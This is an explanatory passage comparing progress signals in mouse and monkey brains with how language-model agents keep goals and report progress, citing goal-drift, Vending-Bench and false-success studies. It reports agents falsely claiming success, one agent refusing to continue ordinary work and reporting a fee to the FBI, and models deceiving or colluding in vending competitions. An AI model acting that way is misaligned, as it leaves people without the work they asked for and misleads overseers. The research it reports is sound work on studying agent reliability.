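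The researchers recorded from the medial frontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain, in seven mice. Of the neurons recorded, 74% were tuned to the mouse's relative progress towards the next reward. Some fired just after the mouse left one reward, others around halfway to the next, and others shortly before it arrived. Most neurons still fired at the same stage when the rewards moved. Simple responses to speed, acceleration, elapsed time or distance did not explain the pattern.

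Relative progress is the fraction of the trip completed, not the number of steps left. A neuron tuned to the halfway point fires with one step left in a two-step trip and with two steps left in a four-step trip. Firing at the right moment therefore requires information about how long the whole trip will be. The mice tended to repeat the same routes, so they could have learned how far along each route they were without planning.

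These neurons kept tracking progress when the goal changed, unlike the first progress probe on the robot policy π0.5. A further test would block a mouse's usual route halfway through a trip. Neurons that normally fire near the goal should fire later if they track how much of the trip remains, but at the usual time if they follow a learned rhythm.

The same neurons are less useful for identifying which reward the mouse is heading to, because a neuron that fires just before every reward can't distinguish the second from the third. Many of the neurons also preferred one of the four parts of the loop, but only about 24% kept that preference between tasks, as expected by chance. El-Gaby and colleagues therefore found no fixed code for "the second goal". This fits the view that a brain, like Botvinick and Plaut's network, can follow a structured task without a dedicated unit for each part.

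Instead, some neurons fired at a fixed lag in the task after a particular step. For example, a neuron might fire two rewards after the mouse visited a certain place, wherever the mouse was by then. Together, a group of such neurons with different lags keeps a record of each step as the mouse goes round the loop. Because the task repeats, a record of what the mouse did almost a full round ago also indicates what it should do next. Like the bit in the T-maze, this memory of the past can specify where the animal is going. Activity in these neurons predicted the mouse's choices well in advance.

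### Saving and keeping count

Monkeys also have neurons that track progress without a visible cue to it. Grabenhorst, Hernadi and Schultz (2016), in *Primate amygdala neurons evaluate the progress of self-defined economic choice sequences*, gave two monkeys a saving task. On each trial, a monkey could save, which increased its stored reward, or spend, which delivered the juice or other liquid it had accumulated. It could save for up to nine trials of about 12 seconds each. A picture showed the interest rate, and the monkeys usually saved for longer when the rate was higher. But no counter showed how many trials they had completed, so they had to keep track themselves.

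The researchers recorded from the amygdala, a brain region that helps evaluate rewards. In a simple analysis, the activity of 194 out of 326 neurons (59%) changed steadily over a saving sequence. When the analysis also accounted for the monkey's choice, the planned length of the sequence and its value, the number fell to 127 (39%). Only 31 neurons, about 10%, tracked progress without also reflecting plans or choices.

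Activity built up at a rate that depended on how long the monkey was going to save. The signal therefore reflected more than the number of completed trials, since the third trial ends a sequence of three but leaves six more in a sequence of nine.

Most of these neurons changed their activity gradually with progress when the monkeys chose for themselves when to save and when to spend, but not when the researchers told them what to do in sequences of similar length. Grabenhorst and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal is part of an internal plan.

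The monkeys' reaction times complicate this interpretation. The monkeys released a key to receive the result of each trial, and did so faster as a sequence went on. This effect was just as strong in the instructed task, where most of the progress-related activity was missing. The monkeys must therefore have had some other source of information about their progress, at least for preparing to collect the reward. The amygdala neurons might still have guided the decision to save or spend, which the monkeys didn't have to make in the instructed task.

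The progress signal also weakened briefly on trials where a monkey made an error, such as releasing the key too early. The weaker signal may have caused the errors, or a lapse of attention may have caused both.

### Monitoring on request

Monitoring progress towards a goal requires more than a progress signal. *The neural basis of monitoring goal progress* (Benn, Webb and colleagues, 2014) separates monitoring into four processes: attending to relevant information, updating a memory of the current state, comparing that state with a target and detecting a difference. For example, someone trying to lose weight steps on the scales, remembers the new weight, compares it with the desired weight and notices that it is still too high. Choosing a new diet would be a separate process.

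The researchers scanned the brains of 20 students while they played two games. In one, the students were harbourmasters who decided which boats could enter a port. Some boats brought fish and others took fish away. In the simplest condition, the students only had to pick out tourist boats. In another, they also worked out the total amount of fish on each trial. The researchers were mainly interested in monitoring that continued over many trials, with or without a target. The second game involved building a pattern of shapes.

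Monitoring progress over time involved frontal and parietal areas associated with attention and working memory. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which earlier studies had linked to detecting conflict, was active when the current state might differ from the desired one. When the target was visual, activity also increased in the cuneus, a visual area at the back of the brain.

This study comes closest to observing a monitor, because its tasks required the students to compare their progress with a target. But because the experimenters told the students what to keep track of, the study can't show whether people monitor progress when nobody asks them to. Someone making their usual morning coffee might not monitor their progress until something goes wrong.

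### Whether behaviour depends on these signals

The mouse and monkey recordings show that brains contain progress signals that can adapt to different goals or plan lengths. But the researchers in all three studies recorded brain activity without changing it, so their results have the same limitation as a probe's.

Brain damage provides some causal evidence, but it is too crude to settle this question. Amygdala damage impairs reward-related behaviour in several species, but the amygdala does much more than track progress. Grabenhorst and colleagues found that 24% of the neurons they recorded reflected only plans and 34% only choices, and damage would affect these too. In a more recent review, *The amygdala and the pursuit of future rewards*, Johnson and Grabenhorst (2025) propose that progress signals guide each choice towards the final goal, and that a breakdown in these signals could make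 people give up too early. They suggest regular performance measurements or daily trackers as a possible remedy. But a tracker might help by reminding people of their goal, so its success would not show that these neurons control persistence.

A direct test would be to activate only the mouse neurons that normally fire just before a reward, while the mouse is near the start of its trip. If the mouse slowed down or began to search for water, the signal would be steerable in the sense used for networks. As a control, the experimenter would also need to activate an equal number of other neurons, since any burst of activity might make a mouse stop.

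The coffee network suggests a different test, which is needed for the neurons that carry a record of earlier steps. Silencing them briefly in the middle of a trip might not affect that trip, because the mouse already knows where it is going. But if its later choices depend on the record, the mouse should be more likely to set off in the wrong direction after the next reward.

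## Language-model agents that keep goals and progress in text

The goal of a language-model agent is usually written in plain words in its prompt, so it can be read directly, unlike a mouse's goal. The agent consists of a language model and a program that runs it in a loop. The program gives the model a text called the context, which contains instructions, a list of tools and a record of the run so far. The model replies, often with a tool call such as a command to run a test or send an email. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that it has finished or when the loop reaches a limit. Many agents also write plans, to-do lists and progress notes.

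The model's weights stay the same throughout a run, so anything the agent keeps from one step to the next must be in its context or in files it can reopen. An instruction such as "minimise the portfolio's carbon emissions" specifies a target separately from the current situation, and anyone with access can rewrite it, so it meets two of the three conditions for an explicit goal representation. The third condition is that the agent's behaviour changes to match when the text is changed. If it does, the agent as a whole has an explicit goal, as a cruise control does, whatever researchers find by probing the activations of models like GPT-OSS-20B. The model itself is then a goal-conditioned policy.

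An agent can easily lose a goal kept in text, because contexts have a maximum length and many programs drop old messages or replace them with a summary. Suppose an operator tells an agent to maximise profits until its fund reaches a certain size, and then to cut emissions. If the summary includes only the profit goal, the agent will probably keep maximising profits after the fund reaches that size, because its context no longer includes the instruction to cut emissions. If the context contains two conflicting goals, the agent's behaviour depends on which one the model has learned to put first.

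### Goal drift in a simulated fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well agents keep to a goal under pressure. Their agents ran a simulated investment fund, buying and selling stocks every quarter. The system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, told them either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. Each stock served only one of these goals. News articles and emails from stakeholders contained arguments for the other goal, but no orders to adopt it. If an agent put 80% of its available budget into stocks that served its assigned goal without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2.

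When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models tested ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93 for the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that the stated goal was the agent's only goal. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of the instructions, since an email from a stakeholder is evidence about what the fund wants.

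In a harder version, agents had to pursue profits temporarily, notice when the fund reached a set size, and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after pursuing the temporary goal for 64 quarters (more than 90,000 tokens). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters.

To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of strings, and they suggest that agents copy patterns from their own past behaviour. However, an agent that copies random strings can't call its tools, which counts as maximum drift. The agents may therefore have been copying a format, which is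 different from adopting an earlier goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure, these models showed almost no drift from their goal over 30 quarters. The researchers then made the test harder by letting models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, reversing the goal in the system prompt partway through a run, or adding a user message that contradicted the system prompt. The table shows results for three models.

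| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard version | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure alone | Kept the goal | Kept the goal | Kept the goal |
| Taking over a drifted run | Returned to the goal | Drifted | Drifted |
| Goal reversed after 15 quarters | Switched | Switched | Did not switch |
| User contradicts the system prompt | Followed the system prompt | Mostly followed the user | Best after the two GPT-5 models |

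The reversal is the most direct test of the third condition, because the researchers changed only the goal and left the rest of the context alone. GPT-5.1 and Gemini followed the new goal, so the text met the condition for those models. For Qwen, 15 quarters of earlier behaviour outweighed the new goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept to the old goal, but usually switched when it could reason at length before acting.

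Many models that recognised the right goal still pursued it incompletely. After a long temporary phase, they spent each new quarterly budget on the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they already held. New money prompted them to buy, but they had no similar cue to review their old holdings. An agent that compared its whole portfolio with its goal would have found the mismatch. The system prompt explicitly instructed these agents to use their entire budget, including stocks they held, so the failure was not simply due to a missing instruction.

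### A year of selling snacks

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can run a simple business for a long time. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, and must order products, stock the machine, set prices and collect the money. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens, but the model sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history at each step. It can also store notes in a scratchpad and two databases.

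Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one person who played once. But it increased its net worth in only three of those runs, while o3-mini did so in four. Averaged across its runs, each model stopped selling before the run ended.

Many of the failures began when the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the products had arrived. This produced an error that the agent could have resolved by waiting a few hours. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime, and refused to continue. It had a record of the expected delivery date and received an error when the products were not there, but it did not respond effectively to the discrepancy.

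Backlund and Petersson argue that a full context does not explain such failures. Across nine models, the day when sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.167 with the day when the 30,000-token context filled up. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its context until day 111, the correlation in their data is 0.81. The higher correlation doesn't prove that a full context causes the failures, because a model that writes more messages per simulated day takes fewer days both to fill its context and to reach any later mistake.

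Changing the memory size gives better evidence. GPT-4o mini did worse with larger memories in tests at 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. Losing old messages therefore does not seem to have been its main problem, although each size had only five runs and the results varied widely.

A later version, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and even the best models earn only a small fraction of that. When Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in a test, Opus 5 had the highest average balance at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

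An agent can end with a low balance without having lost track of its goal. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less but behaved better than earlier models, some of which had used deception to make money. Poor pricing or competition can also lower the balance. As *AutoVend* (2026) points out, final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, so these scores can't show how often the newest models still derail.

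### Do the notes guide the agent?

In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a daily summary in its scratchpad, including sales, stock and whether the day had been good, but never read it back. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing the summary may still have helped, as reasoning in text often does. Each summary also stayed in the model's context for a while. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the scratchpad heavily but hardly sold anything. Because the researchers did not run the same model without a scratchpad, we can't tell how much the notes contributed.

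Removing an agent's notes would show whether they help, but an experimenter has to change their content to test whether the agent uses it. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, proposes a test of this kind for plans, memories and other stored text. An agent passes if its actions change when the decisive information changes and stay the same when irrelevant details change.

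Suppose a coding agent has a five-item to-do list, and an experimenter marks the unfinished fourth item as done. If the agent skips to the fifth item, it is using the list to choose its next step. If it does the fourth item anyway, it may not be using the list, or it may have checked the files and found that the work was missing. The experimenter can distinguish these two explanations by giving another copy of the agent the same altered list with the fourth item actually finished. If that copy moves on to the fifth item, the agent is monitoring the work itself. Editing the list is the textual counterpart of writing "one step left" into a robot's activations, with the advantage that the agent could have written the edited list itself.

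### Declaring a task done

Agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs in which models handled requests such as changing a flight or refunding an order. A database showed whether each task had been completed. In 36% of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent's final message claimed success. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

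An agent that monitors its progress can misjudge it, so one false claim doesn't show that the agent is merely imitating reports of success. It is more informative to compare how often the agent claims success after real successes and after failures:

D = P(claim | success) − P(claim | failure)

An agent that always ends with "done" has a D of zero, because its reports carry no information about whether it succeeded. An agent that claims success in 95% of its successful runs and 36% of its failed ones has a D of 0.59. But the second agent might only be recognising which tasks are hard, and the probes on coding agents may also have measured only task difficulty.

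Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping and then record "success" or "fail" in a database. Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" whenever they finished, so their D was zero. Their designers may have set them up this way. The other two sometimes recorded "fail", but still recorded "success" in 76% of the failed runs where they recorded a result. The rate was 75% for the design that included a step for reflecting on its code and 77% for the other. The two designs differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that reflection does not help. The models behind them were also much older than those in the customer-service runs.

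Robot tasks allow a clearer comparison because an agent can wrongly report either success or failure. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents had to judge whether they had succeeded from camera images, the robot's state and contact feedback. Over 75 attempts each, GPT-6 Astra ended with a correct assessment more often than Claude Opus 5, including when the task had failed. Astra must therefore have correctly reported some failures, which it could not have done if it always reported success. Some runs reached a limit and ended before the agent gave an assessment.

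*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) separates reaching the goal from reporting it. Some agents in simulated environments reported success without making any progress. According to the paper, the test can't show whether such an agent misjudged the situation or simply used the report to end the run. Agents also commonly reached the goal without reporting it. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 runs but did not report it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake only four times. InternVL3.5-38B could evidently reach the goal without reliably detecting that it had done so.

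An agent's report of completion can also be accurate for only one stage of its task. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which qwen3.7-max was assigned a research project. After about 65 seconds, it announced that it had completed the first stage, offered to take further instructions and stopped. The paper counts this as premature termination because the agent had produced a hypothesis but no experiment. The agent may have been following the pattern of a conversation, in which a turn normally ends with an offer of further help.

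### When a separate monitor helps

One remedy is to have another model judge whether the agent has finished. Advani tried five language models as judges of the customer-service runs, with several kinds of prompt. The highest AUC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it when Advani removed the agent's final message. Giving the judges the full task specification did not raise the highest score. The judges tended to accept confident closing statements as evidence of success.

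A simple classifier based on the frequencies of words and word pairs reached an AUC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. Advani reports that, when each method flags a tenth of the runs, this classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. These percentages are not comparable, because the published precision figures imply that about 7% of the runs given to the classifier were false successes, compared with about 45% of those given to the judge. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags only a tenth of them can catch no more than 22% of the false successes. The difference in AUC does not depend on these proportions, so the classifier still seems better, though by less than the reported percentages suggest.

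The classifier would also reject good work. Of 1,000 runs in which the agent claims success, about 70 would be false successes. The classifier would flag 100 runs, about 50 of them false successes and 50 sound. Rejecting every flagged run automatically would lose about 5% of the good ones, so it would be safer to have a person review them. The classifier also works much less well when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, which suggests that it learns words typical of failed runs in one setting and does not measure progress.

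Checking the actual state seems more promising. In the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the database, false claims of success made up 45% and 47% of failures. They made up 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the device. The customer may have been monitoring progress for the agent by reporting that the phone still didn't work. Advani warns that telecom was the only domain of this kind and also differed from the others in other ways. A controlled test would use the same telecom tasks but prevent the customer from checking the device.

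### Settling on one reading

An agent can also fail because it settles on an interpretation of the evidence too early. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in the activations of Llama-3.1-70B. They ran the model ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to search for documents. They recorded its activations after the fourth step of each run and measured how similar these were across runs of the same question. They call high similarity "representational commitment".

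Questions with more similar hidden states at that point varied less in the total number of steps (correlation −0.35), and the same pattern appeared in two other models. Hidden states therefore contain some information about whether the agent's behaviour has settled, but not about whether its answer is right. Average similarity (where 1 means that the hidden states point in the same direction) was 0.90 for questions the agent usually answered correctly and 0.93 for those it consistently answered wrongly, and the difference was not significant.

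The agent may also have settled because it kept finding the same documents. The similarity of the texts that different runs had read predicted variation better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta accounted for those texts, the hidden states no longer correlated significantly with variation. The correlation was also near zero for hard questions (−0.02), compared with −0.57 for easy ones.

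Mehta and Datta then inserted an instruction to commit to a strategy at the third step, and compared it with neutral text of the same length. Variation was 28% lower with the instruction than with the neutral text, partly because the neutral text seemed to increase variation. Compared with the unaltered agent, the reduction was only 15% and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy was 91% with the instruction, 90% with the neutral text and 92% with neither, so steadier behaviour did not lead to more correct answers. Telling an agent to commit could even lower accuracy if its first interpretation is wrong.

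*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that early confidence in an answer strongly predicts flawed reasoning. This does not contradict Mehta and Datta's result, which concerns similarity between runs rather than confidence within one run. Ten runs can have similar hidden states because the agent has read the same page in each, even if it is not yet confident of the answer in any of them.

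### What ordinary use cannot isolate

Observing agents in everyday use can reveal which failures occur, but rarely which part of the system prevents them. Suppose a coding agent breaks a test, repairs it and finishes a three-hour job. Its plan may have kept it on task. It may also have reacted to an error message, which requires no comparison with a plan, or the surrounding program may have prevented it from stopping while a test was failing. If the user corrected the agent, then a person was monitoring its progress. A product update may change the model, its instructions and its memory software at the same time, so comparing performance before and after doesn't separate their effects.

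Even if a complete log shows that an agent wrote a plan before it acted, the plan may not have caused the action, because both could have followed from the original request. To test this, developers can save the full state of a run, including files and context, and restart it with one thing changed, such as removing the plan, altering one line of it, or switching off the final check. They would need many restarts for each version, since language-model agents often act differently from the same starting point. They would also need to count how often a check stops a run that would have succeeded, because a check that rejects every run catches every failure but is useless.
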